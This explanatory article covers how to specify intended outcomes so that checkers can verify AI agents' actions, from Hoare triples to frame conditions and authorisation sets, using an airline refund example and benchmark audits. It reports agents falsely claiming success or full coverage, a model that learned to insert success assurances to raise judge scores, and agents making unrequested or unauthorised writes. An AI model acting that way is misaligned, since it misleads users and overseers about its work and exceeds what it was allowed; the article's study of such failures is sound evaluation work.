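# Specifying intended outcomes so that an AI agent's actions can be checked automatically

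## What a postcondition check is

A postcondition check is an automatic test of whether a stated condition holds after an action or task has finished. Programmers have attached such conditions to their code for decades. The same idea now applies to AI agents, which cancel bookings, edit files and send messages for people who rarely watch each step. A program can check the result only if someone has first written down what the result should be, in a form the program can test.

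An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. The model writes a request to an outside program, the software runs it and returns the reply, and the model picks its next step. A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments and reply. The state is everything recorded in the environment at one moment, such as database rows, files and settings. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages and tool calls during the task.

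The following sections use an invented example. A customer writes to an airline's agent: "Cancel my Thursday flight and get me the refund." The airline's records hold two active bookings: R1, a refundable Thursday flight that cost £420, and R2, a Saturday flight that cost £310. The refund list is empty. The agent might make one tool call to cancel R1 and another to refund £420, then tell the customer that everything is settled. The trace records the calls and the message, but checking whether R1 is cancelled and the refund list has an entry requires looking at the state.

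An agent's report can differ from the actual outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

### Why the agent's report is not enough

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so asking the agent whether it succeeded is not a reliable check, though it would be the simplest. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program compares the final state with the expected one. Of the 393 airline runs that failed, 45% ended with the agent claiming success, which is roughly one in ten of all airline runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also inspect the state,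 only 3% of failed runs ended this way, but one such domain is not enough to show that the customer's ability to inspect the state made the difference.

Newer models have the same fault. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a folder. They used only the trace to determine which files each agent had read, and applied a lenient test: a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool's output. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report claimed full coverage or did not mention the missed files.

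*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) that coding agents gave to real developers. This is not the share of tasks that failed, because an agent can report good work inaccurately or unfinished work accurately. For the same reason, a report is weak evidence of whether the task succeeded.

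A checker is the program or model that decides, in the agent's place, whether the evidence meets a specification. The specification is a written, machine-testable statement meant to capture the result the user wants. The evidence is whatever the checker can read when it judges, such as the state before and after the agent acts, the trace, or a screenshot.

### The Hoare triple

The standard notation for what an action should achieve is the Hoare triple:

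{P} a {Q}

Here *a* is the action, P is the precondition, which must hold before the action, and Q is the postcondition, which must hold once the action is finished. Read aloud, the triple is: "if P is true before *a* starts, and *a* finishes, then Q is true afterwards." For the airline's cancellation tool:

{R1 is active} cancel(R1) {R1 is cancelled}

The idea came from attempts to prove programs correct. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart and required every step to preserve the chain: if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out must be true as well. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over from flowcharts to program text and introduced the triple. (Hoare wrote it P{Q}R, with the program in the middle; the braces moved later.)

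The words "and *a* finishes" mean that the triple guarantees the postcondition only if *a* finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and its postcondition requires that x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. The proof shows that the answer is right if the program stops, but not that the program stops. When y = 0, the program keeps subtracting zero and never stops. The triple is still true in that case, because no end state exists to contradict it. Similarly, if an agent's tool call never returns, a checker can't use the triple to determine what the call changed while it ran.

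Nor does a postcondition have to name one right answer. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of how well language models write such conditions, illustrates this with a triple for finding the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list *a* is not empty. The postcondition has two parts:

retval ∈ a, and for every x in a, retval ≥ x

In words, the returned value is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. This describes the result but not how to find it, so the same two lines can test any program on any non-empty list.

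Hoare's rule of composition chains two triples when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. If cancelling an active R1 leaves it cancelled, and refunding requires a cancelled booking and leaves a £420 entry in the refund list, then making the two calls in order guarantees the refund entry. It doesn't guarantee that R1 is still cancelled at the end, which must be stated separately. This is an example of a frame condition (what an action must leave unchanged), which a later section covers.

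### Design by contract

Floyd and Hoare used preconditions and postconditions to prove properties of a program from its text. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) describes checking the same conditions while the program runs. Meyer modeled this on commercial contracts. For example, a Paris courier must deliver within four hours if the client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy. In Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, each routine has a "require" clause for its precondition and an "ensure" clause for its postcondition. When monitoring is on, the program tests the precondition on entry to the routine and the postcondition on exit, and a violation interrupts execution.

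Two features of this scheme also apply to agents. First, a postcondition can refer to the state before the routine ran. For example, when a routine adds a node to a tree, its postcondition can require the number of children to equal the *old* number plus one, so the checker has to save the old number before the routine runs. Second, which condition is broken determines where the bug is. A broken precondition means the bug is in the caller, and a broken postcondition means it is in the routine. The agent is therefore at fault if it tries to cancel a booking that does not exist, but the tool is at fault if the agent correctly requests the cancellation of R1 and R1 stays active.

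A tool contract consists of a tool's precondition and postcondition. *StateMirror* (2026) applies preconditions to coding agents, classing a proposed call as hallucinated if any condition it depends on is false in the current state. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses both preconditions and postconditions. Its system keeps a list of trusted facts, offers the model only tools whose preconditions the list satisfies, and adds a tool's result to the list only if the result passes the postcondition.

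ToolGate's postcondition checks the tool's reply, not the airline's database, so a well-formed reply of "cancelled" would pass even if the booking were still active. Discarding a bad reply keeps it out of the agent's reasoning but doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### What a one-line request lacks

Hoare held that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that proof can establish this if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. For ordinary software, someone usually has described them at least in part, through documentation, a test suite, or perhaps a contract. These are worth writing because a routine runs many times against the same description. Plenty of software has no formal specification, but it at least has fixed routines for which someone could write one.

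A request to an agent arrives once, in a sentence, and the agent acts on it minutes later. Tool contracts can specify part of the intended outcome. The airline can write down in advance what cancelling any booking should do, but not that this customer means R1 and expects £420.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number gone altogether. A short postcondition separates the two, but no program can tell which postcondition is right, because the only authority on that is the user. (Requests with several reasonable readings get their own section.)

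So someone has to add what the request leaves out. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) is a guide to an Anthropic product in which a second model checks an agent's work. It advises that the criteria should always be more specific than the task. In its example, the task asks for a business brief that covers the finances of a named charging company, and the criteria require the net profit or loss from the company's annual or quarterly filing, cited to the filing itself. The checker rejected a draft that cited a press release on the regulator's website, which the task as worded would have allowed.

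### False acceptances and false rejections

The intended set, I, contains every end state the user would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. The accepted set, A, contains every end state the checker passes. A false acceptance is a state in A but not in I, and a false rejection is a state in I but not in A. If the check is perfect, the two sets are the same.

Suppose the airline's specification reads: "R1 is cancelled, and the refund list holds exactly one entry, £420 for R1." Suppose also that the customer wants to keep the Saturday flight and does not mind how many instalments the refund is paid in.

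| End state | In I? | In A? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 cancelled, R2 active, one refund of £420 | yes | yes | correct acceptance |
| R1 and R2 both cancelled, one refund of £420 | no | yes | false acceptance |
| R1 cancelled, R2 active, refunds of £400 and £20 for R1 | yes | no | false rejection |
| R1 and R2 active, no refund | no | no | correct rejection |

The specification is too loose in one place and too strict in another. Adding "R2 is still active" removes the false acceptance. Replacing "exactly one entry" with "entries for R1 that add up to £420" removes the false rejection. Tightening or loosening the whole specification would fix one error but could cause more of the other.

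These definitions are written from the user's point of view, and other parties may judge a case differently. Anthropic reports that, in a τ²-bench booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. The benchmark marked it as a failure. That is a false rejection by the definition used here, though an airline might well have called it a failure too.

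### Where the fault can lie

Suppose the customer never receives the money. The specification may not match the intention. If it requires only that R1 be cancelled, the checker passes a run with an empty refund list, and that verdict is correct under the specification. Or the specification may be right but the checker cannot access the relevant fact, perhaps because the refund list belongs to a payment company and the checker reads only the bookings table or a confirmation page. Or the action itself may have failed, for example because the refund call timed out, in which case a verdict of failure is correct.

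A check can return "fail" because the condition is too strict, because the copy of the database is out of date, or because the refund is missing. These faults need different repairs (a better specification, better evidence, or a better agent or tool), and the verdict alone is not enough to identify which fault occurred.

A checker can have the right specification and still misjudge the evidence. Advani gave language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the traces of τ²-bench runs and the full task specification, then asked whether the agent had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. The models gave higher marks to runs that ended with confident wording, regardless of the outcome. Yang and colleagues had more success with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim in a report with the preceding trace. With detailed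 guidance, it reached 93% on a combined accuracy measure, about 13 points higher than with a one-line instruction. The two studies used different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but how well a checker reads a trace clearly depends on the model and on what it has to look for.

### Three uses

During live operation, a check determines whether an agent may continue, must try again or should call a person. In Nowicki and Bhat's product, the checker returns a list of gaps and the agent revises, for up to three rounds by default. When the task is to issue a refund, a false acceptance leaves the customer without the money. A false rejection may only cause a delay, but it can also lead the agent to repeat a refund that already went through and pay the customer twice.

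In benchmark scoring, the same kind of check runs after the agent finishes a task and uses an expected result that the task's writers recorded. τ²-bench awards 1 if the final state matches and 0 otherwise. Errors in these checks distort comparisons between models rather than harming a customer, and they can go unnoticed for a long time if the score looks plausible. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task or its checker is usually broken.

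The third use is as a training reward, which pushes a model towards A, the states the checker passes, whether or not they lie in I. A false acceptance that agents would almost never reach in ordinary use can therefore become common. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator which rewards claims of success may teach agents to make them. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how tools would reply to an agent. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from the judging model rose while its accuracy did not.

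## Stating the result that should hold

Authors usually write the intended result in one of four forms, whether the check is for a live refund, a benchmark score or a training reward. They specify a complete end state that the agent must reach, a condition on the end state, a required difference between the start and end states, or a list of assertions that must all pass.

Comparing them on the flight example takes a little more detail. Suppose each entry in the airline's refund list has an identifier, a booking, an amount, a payment method and a time of creation. The customer paid by card and wants the £420 back on the card. Now take three end states, all with R1 cancelled and R2 still active:

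- Card refund: the list holds one entry, £420 for R1, paid to the card.
- No refund: the list is empty.
- Travel credit: the list holds one entry, £420 for R1, but as credit that the customer can spend only with the airline.

The customer would accept only the card refund.

### Four ways to write it

Let s₀ be the state before the agent starts and s_T the state when it stops. A reference state, s*, is the single end state that a task's author recorded as correct, and the check is plain equality:

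s_T = s*

For the flight, s* is a copy of the whole database with R1 cancelled, R2 active and one refund entry of £420 for R1, paid to the card.

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a state. The check passes if

Q(s_T) = true

Here Q could be "R1 is cancelled, and the refunds for R1 add up to £420". Many databases satisfy Q, but only one equals s*.

A state difference describes the change and not the result:

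Δ(s₀, s_T) = D*

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this form for 224 office tasks on working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their program saves every table before and after the run and computes three sets:

added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

modified = {(x, x′) : x and x′ have the same key, and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "in the first table but not in the second", and a key is the identifier a row keeps when its other values change. The first two lines have to compare keys because comparing whole rows would also count an edited row as one deletion and one addition. For the flight, D* has one modified row (R1 goes from active to cancelled) and one added row (a £420 refund for R1), and nothing else may change.

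In an assertion list, each assertion aᵢ returns 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the check passes if the product is 1:

a₁(s_T) × a₂(s_T) × … × a_m(s_T) = 1

For the flight, a₁ is "R1 is cancelled", a₂ is "the refunds for R1 add up to £420" and a₃ is "every refund for R1 goes to the card".

| Specification as written above | Card refund | No refund | Travel credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state | accept | reject | reject |
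| Predicate | accept | reject | accept |
| State difference | accept | reject | accept |
| Assertion list | accept | reject | reject |

The predicate and the difference accept the travel credit because their author forgot to mention the payment method, and adding "paid to the card" would fix both. But the form still determines what happens when the author forgets a fact. With a reference state, the checker compares every field the author has not exempted, so it catches the wrong payment method even if the author never thought about payment methods. With a predicate, any field the author doesn't name can hold any value. A state difference with a "nothing else may change" rule falls between the two, because it rejects an unexpected row but allows any value in the unnamed fields of an expected row.

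An assertion list is logically a predicate whose parts are joined by "and", but it lets the checker report which part failed. In the travel-credit state only a₃ fails, which shows that the problem is the payment method. In the no-refund state only a₂ fails. Assertion a₃ passes because "every refund for R1 goes to the card" is true when there are no refunds. If an author dropped a₂ as redundant, the remaining assertions would accept a state with no refund.

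If the starting state is fixed and known, a reference state and a difference carry the same information, since applying D* to s₀ gives s*. The difference is more useful when the starting state can't be known in advance. An airline's live database changes every minute, so nobody could record its full expected state after one cancellation, but they could still specify "one new refund for R1". Other customers' bookings would also appear in the difference. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each run its own fresh copy of the services.

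Specifying a difference also guards against counting a result that existed beforehand. If the refund list held a £420 entry for R1 before the agent started, the second half of Q would already be true, and the agent could satisfy Q just by cancelling the booking.

### Partial work

An assertion in Agent-Diff names a type of change, a table, constraints on some fields and an expected number of matching rows. The verdict on a whole task *t* is

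Pass(t) = clean(t) × [every assertion holds]

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and clean(t) is 1 only if an assertion or a list of ignored fields accounts for every change in the database. Pysklo and colleagues also publish a score that gives a clean run credit for each assertion it satisfies. With two assertions, one for the cancellation and one for the refund, an agent that cancels R1 and forgets the money would get half the credit on this score and nothing on Pass.

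The choice between partial credit and pass rate can change how models rank. Grok-4.1-fast scored 74.9 with partial credit, slightly above Gemini-3-flash at 73.8, but it passed only 52% of tasks outright, compared with Gemini's 67%. Partial credit is useful for seeing how far an agent got, but the pass rate is the better guide for a customer waiting for £420.

A product of assertions protects against partial work only if the author has written an assertion for each part. If the predicate Q contained only "R1 is cancelled", it would accept all three end states, including the one with no refund.

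### Fields to ignore or compare loosely

Taken literally, s_T = s* would reject almost every run. The airline's system gives each new refund a fresh identifier and the current time, so the agent's entry would differ from the author's even if the agent did everything right. The workable version is

π(s_T) = π(s*)

where π strips out or simplifies the fields that may vary. (The table above assumes that π drops the refund's identifier and creation time.) Choosing π is part of writing the specification, because any mistake in a field that π removes will pass.

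How the checker should treat an identifier depends on where it came from. Booking R1 existed before the request, so the refund must be attached to R1. The refund's own number is arbitrary, so the checker shouldn't require a particular value. But if a payments table refers to the refund by that number, the checker should confirm that the number matches in both tables. Ignoring the number in both tables would let a payment point to somebody else's refund.

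Pysklo and colleagues ignore timestamps such as "updated_at", which only record when a row last changed. Other time fields are part of the intended result. In one of their calendar tasks, the agent has to schedule a meteor-watching party for midnight on Saturday, and an event at noon would be a failure. The task writer therefore has to decide which time fields to check, or set the test environment's clock to a fixed time so that every run records the same time.

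Free text is the hardest of the three. If the cancellation form has a box for the reason, "change of plans" and "plans have changed" are equally good, but an exact comparison would reject one of them. A check that ignored the box would accept anything. Agent-Diff allows a middle option, a substring test, which requires only that the text contain a given phrase. This works for names and booking numbers but much less well for meaning, since a note reading "refund refused" would pass a test for the word "refund".

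### Too strict or too loose

Even with a well-chosen π, a reference state rejects good results that its author did not foresee. For example, s* and the state difference both reject the refund paid in two instalments, because each allows only a single refund entry. Q and the assertion list accept it because they add up the amounts.

An author who records a reference state has to be sure that no other end state would be acceptable, while one who writes a predicate has to think of the ways a run could satisfy it and still leave the customer worse off. The second task is harder to finish, because there is usually another way that the author has missed.

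In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the checkers and instruct it to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct results from wrong ones. For example, a check should test the type of an error message and not its exact wording. For the flight, the rule favours checking the refund's total and payment method over counting its entries. The rule is sensible, but it is only as good as the check writer's list of wrong results. Someone who has never thought of travel credit will loosen the check on payment method too.

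Both errors survive expert review. Zhang and colleagues describe the case of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software and tests check the repairs. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid repair. The cleaned-up version drew its 500 tasks from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

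### How τ²-bench compares states

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines five criteria that a task can use: a database comparison, assertions about the final state, plain-language assertions about the conversation, a check that the agent gave the user certain information, and a check that particular tool calls took place. The airline and telecom tasks use these criteria quite differently.

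The airline tasks use a reference state, which the benchmark produces by replaying a solution. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced this process through the code. Each task comes with a sequence of tool calls that its author considered correct. The evaluator runs these calls and computes a hash of the whole resulting database. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data. Identical databases have the same hash, and a change to any field almost certainly alters it. The evaluator then hashes the database the agent left and compares the two hashes. Because the same tools produce both databases, a faulty tool can introduce the same error into both, which the comparison would not detect.

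Pysklo and colleagues describe the original τ-bench, the source of this comparison, as checking only the target state and missing accidental changes elsewhere. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues read the airline code, an accidental change to any record would alter the hash. A hash can't show where two databases differ, however.

In telecom, where the agent helps a customer fix a phone, Barres and colleagues use only assertions about the final state. They build each task from small parts, each with three kinds of function. In one part, the first function creates the problem by switching airplane mode on, the second solves it by switching airplane mode off, and the third asserts a condition that the final state must meet, such as the phone's service status being "connected". Combining such parts gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

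A program then tests every task before any agent sees it. It applies the problem and the solution, then confirms that all the assertions hold and that the task does not count as solved until every solution step has run. The second check rules out sets of assertions that already hold at the start or partway through the solution, but not ones that also hold in other wrong end states. For example, an assertion that the service is connected would still hold if the agent had also moved the customer to a more expensive plan.

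A reference state can also be wrong. According to the leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark have known faults, including incorrect answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the series, released a successor, τ³-bench, in March 2026, according to Barres. It includes many corrections from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Comparison with a reference state remains in use. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which tests agents that build a form for the user to fill in, scores its 1,000 tasks by whether the final database exactly matches the reference.

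### How Thinkingbox combines its checks

Thinkingbox, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduce, is an isolated environment for testing agents on business tasks. Its benchmark has 507 of them, covering online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two internal support desks. After each run, a program extracts the side effects e, meaning the lasting changes in the database:

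e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ)

Here ρ is the trace. The joint verdict multiplies m separate checks, each worth 0 or 1:

V = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵐ cᵢ(s_T, e, ρ)

The check results are multiplied together, so one failed check makes the product 0. In all 507 tasks, the main check compares the final database with a reference state, first by hash and then, if the hashes differ, field by field. The field-level report separates wrong values, missing rows and extra rows, unlike the hash-only check in τ²-bench's airline tasks. Only this check counts in 477 tasks. The other 30 add yes-or-no questions about the agent's final message, which a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) answers. These questions cover requirements that don't affect the database, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification to the guest.

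Suppose the flight task had two checks, c₁ for the database and c₂ for whether the final message correctly describes the refund. An agent that pays £420 to the card but tells the customer to expect travel credit gets c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so V = 0. Without c₂, the same run would pass. Li and colleagues accept that such runs can pass in the 477 database-only tasks because they want a verdict that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

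Because reference states are strict, the tasks were chosen to have one correct end state each, and workflows with several defensible outcomes were left out. Exact comparison is reasonable under that restriction. It would be much riskier on unfiltered customer requests, which can have several defensible outcomes.

Li and colleagues also measured how many failures weaker checks would have missed. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed the full check. In 84.9% of those failures, the agent still ended the conversation cleanly, with a final message and no open question. In 80.9%, it had also made at least one tool call that changes data. In 67.2%, both of these were true and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. A checker that looked only for these three signs would have passed about 54,000 failed runs.

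The database comparison found a wrong field value in 77.6% of the failures, an unwanted extra change in 43.3% and a missing change in 25.4% (one run can have all three). These figures depend on the reference states being correct. If some of the "wrong" values were harmless variations, the true number of failures is lower, though probably not by enough to make the weaker checks adequate.

### Why the order of steps doesn't matter

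A database comparison checks only the final state, so two runs that leave identical databases get the same verdict. An agent can therefore read the refund rules first or last, ask the customer an extra question, or retry after an error, and still pass. The airline tasks in τ²-bench store a sequence of tool calls, but the database check uses it only to produce the reference state. Tasks that include the benchmark's fifth criterion are an exception, because that criterion looks for particular calls. Li and colleagues went further and removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of calls.

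This holds only if the route the agent takes leaves no trace in the final state. Suppose the agent cancels R2 by mistake, notices, and books the same Saturday flight again. The new booking has a new number and R2 is still cancelled, so a comparison with the reference state fails, even though the customer has a seat on the right flight. If the airline's system lets the agent reactivate R2 under its old number instead, the final database matches and the run passes, even though someone else could have taken the seat while R2 was cancelled.

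## Stating what must stay unchanged

A reference state rules out unrequested changes by itself, but a predicate needs a frame condition to do so. Without one, the predicate "R1 is cancelled, and the refunds for R1 add up to £420" accepts a run that also cancels R2.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes an innocent task but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. These runs are easy to miss because a user who sees the requested result has little reason to look further.

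### The frame problem

An action leaves almost everything unchanged, far too much for anyone to list. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in 1969, when they tried to prove in formal logic that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a phone number and dialling it. Their axioms described what each step achieves, but the proof failed because the axioms didn't guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after opening the phone book. They could add that as an assumption, but with n actions and m facts they might need n × m such assumptions. An airline system with 50 tools and 1,000 fields could need 50,000, nearly all of them trivial, such as "refunding a booking does not change the departure time".

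One suggested solution is to list what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. Raymond Reiter proposed a formal version, the "frame default", in 1980. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it remained untested and suspect for years, until advances in logic programming and in solvers for logical formulas vindicated it. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) addressed the same problem for program procedures in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*.

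A checker can test this presumption. Let M be the set of items that may change, and let s(x) be the value of item x in state s. The usual frame condition is

for every x not in M: s_T(x) = s₀(x)

If "absent" counts as a value, the formula also covers rows that the agent adds or deletes. In the flight example, M contains R1's status and the refund list. R2 is outside M, so cancelling it breaks the condition.

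The formula's usefulness depends on M. If M contains the whole database, every run passes. In *AutoFraming* (2026), a language model writes frame conditions for C functions, a proof tool checks each draft, and the model revises it. The model could pass the check in the same way, by weakening the condition. The system therefore rejects any revision that drops the list of what a function may write, or that hides a write the calling code could observe.

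Tool contracts can also contain frame conditions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider label a tool "read-only", which amounts to an empty M, or "idempotent", which means that repeating a call has no further effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the protocol treats these labels as advisory. A checker therefore can't take a read-only label as proof that nothing changed.

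### Two refunds instead of one

The formula restricts only what is outside M. The agent has to add a row to the refund list, so the list must be in M. The agent can then add any number of rows without breaking the frame condition. Suppose the postcondition is "R1 is cancelled and a refund of £420 for R1 exists". An agent that issues this refund twice satisfies both the postcondition and the frame condition, even though the airline overpays by £420.

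A count repairs this:

number of new refunds for R1 = 1

Together with the condition on the amount, this rejects the second payment. Requiring a total of £420 would also reject it, because the duplicate brings the total to £840. Totals work for money, but for messages, calendar invitations or songs in a queue, the author needs to specify a count.

An agent can create duplicates even when it follows the request carefully. For example, it may repeat a payment after a timeout because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. A later section covers this problem.

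### An audit of AppWorld and WorkArena

The checkers in two established benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, miss some unrequested changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music, messages and files, and its tests examine the changes an agent made to the database. WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items through a browser on ServiceNow, a platform for running company support desks. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested both checkers by adapting mutation testing, in which an engineer plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich planted the faults in correct runs to see whether the benchmark's checker caught them.

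Each test began with the benchmark's own solution to a task. Abrich made one edit by hand, omitting or altering requested work or adding something unrequested. A program then ran the edited solution from a fresh start, using the benchmark's normal actions. Separate code inspected the resulting state before the unmodified checker graded the run. A pass counted as a false acceptance only if that inspection confirmed the unwanted effect.

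| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | False acceptances | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Last write repeated | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Extra form field filled | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The nine other passes in WorkArena were harmless, because the field that Abrich left blank already held the requested value by default. In AppWorld's 33 other passes, repeating the call produced no additional write, as when an agent "likes" a song it has already liked. Abrich leaves these unconfirmed because the inspection counted writes without comparing their values.

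The six false acceptances in AppWorld come from two task templates with three variants each. In one template, the agent has to send a payment request to every coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run in Abrich's example sends three requests, and the edited run sends a fourth that duplicates one of them. The tests include frame conditions that check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any earlier request. But the task requires adding to the table of requests, and the tests match new requests to expected ones by receiver, so the duplicate merges with the original. In the other template, the edited run adds one song to a queue twice, and the tests don't detect this because they compare the songs as a set, which ignores repeats.

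Abrich then added one assertion to a copy of each template's tests. For the first template, it required exactly one new request for each coworker who owed money. For the second, it required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. These copies rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, including one in which the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for. A count rules out duplicates but not other unwanted changes, so an author who wants to rule out unrequested playback also has to keep the player's state out of M.

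WorkArena's form checker does have a frame condition, but the record of a violation is usually erased before the check. A script in the web page monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a flag if one changes. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich called the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which a field that the task didn't mention had a new value. These runs covered 12 fields on two forms. Another 48 planned comparisons were unusable, mostly because of a mismatch in serial numbers.

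The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the checker after each of the agent's steps, which helps if the agent fills in fields and submits the form in separate steps. In that setting, the checker caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. It also caught the four that filled a drop-down menu last, but it gave full reward to the eight that filled a text box or a link to another record last. According to Abrich, it missed these because a browser reports a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves it, which in these runs happened on the click that submitted the form. A repaired checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

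Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' source code, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how often agents fall into them. For the same reason, the contrast between missed extras and caught omissions partly reflects where Abrich looked. (Abrich's company also develops tools for checking whether an automated action had its intended effect.)

Other evidence suggests that duplicates are uncommon in ordinary runs. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, searched the traces from their own tests for unrequested writes. An agent working through a command line created two records instead of one in 2 of 200 form-filling runs, and the checker scored one of those runs as a success. The same agent sent a write in 9 of 465 runs that asked only for information. In one such task, three of the four models tried to replace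 an access token with a new one when asked only to read it out. These counts are approximate because they come from traces, not the final state. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks, where one write can set off others.

### The effect on training

The gap in AppWorld matters even if few agents today make the errors that its tests miss, because developers also use those tests to compute training rewards. Abrich examined three published methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, which all calculate the reward from the test results alone. Each reports training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes the three work-dinner tasks. A run that bills a coworker twice passes the same tests as the correct run, so it gets the same maximum reward.

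Training on that reward would not push a model towards duplicates, since they bring no extra reward. It also would not correct a model that already produced them. Abrich did not train a model, so whether duplicates become more common in practice is an open question.

Agents sometimes repeat the call without prompting. Among the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those sent an identical request again. In six of those 29 runs, both copies ended up in the database. All 29 failed, nine of them at least partly because a test required exactly one new request. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends checking such counts.

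### Authorisation sets

A frame condition can restrict the agent's writes instead of the final state. An authorisation set lists the writes that the user has permitted, and any other write is a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) builds a benchmark, SABench, on this idea, with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its formula is

unauthorised = W \ (E ∪ B)

W is the set of writes the agent successfully made, E is the set the user explicitly authorised, and B is a small set of bookkeeping writes. The record of each write lists its tool, action, target, the fields it changed and whether it reached anyone outside the organisation. A separate test replays the writes on the starting state and checks whether they achieve the goal.

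In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's email complaining about a software timeout. E contains one write, a reply to that email, addressed to its sender. The ticket system also holds an open ticket about the same complaint, and four of the eleven models tested added a comment to the ticket. They reached the goal, but the comment is in neither E nor B, so it counts as unauthorised.

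The bookkeeping allowance lets an agent mark an email as read, but only if it also replies to, forwards, archives, deletes or moves that email. The calendar and ticket tools have no such allowance.

For the flight, E would contain the cancellation of R1 and the refund of £420. If an agent cancelled R2 by mistake and then reactivated it, the database would be the same as after a correct run, but both writes would still be in the trace and outside E. If the airline's cancellation tool had a bug that also cancelled R2, state comparison would catch it, but an authorisation set would not, because the agent never requested that change. Since W is a set, two identical refunds also count as one write, the same weakness as in AppWorld's song queue, so the goal test would have to count the refunds.

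### What SABench found

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal.

The second figure depends heavily on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent's instructions say to ask in such cases, so E is empty and any write counts as a violation. The agents wrote before asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. Because the tasks have no goal conditions, every run on them also counts as reaching the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that reached the goal and broke the authorisation boundary. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) contained an unauthorised write, which is the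 better estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also does something unauthorised.

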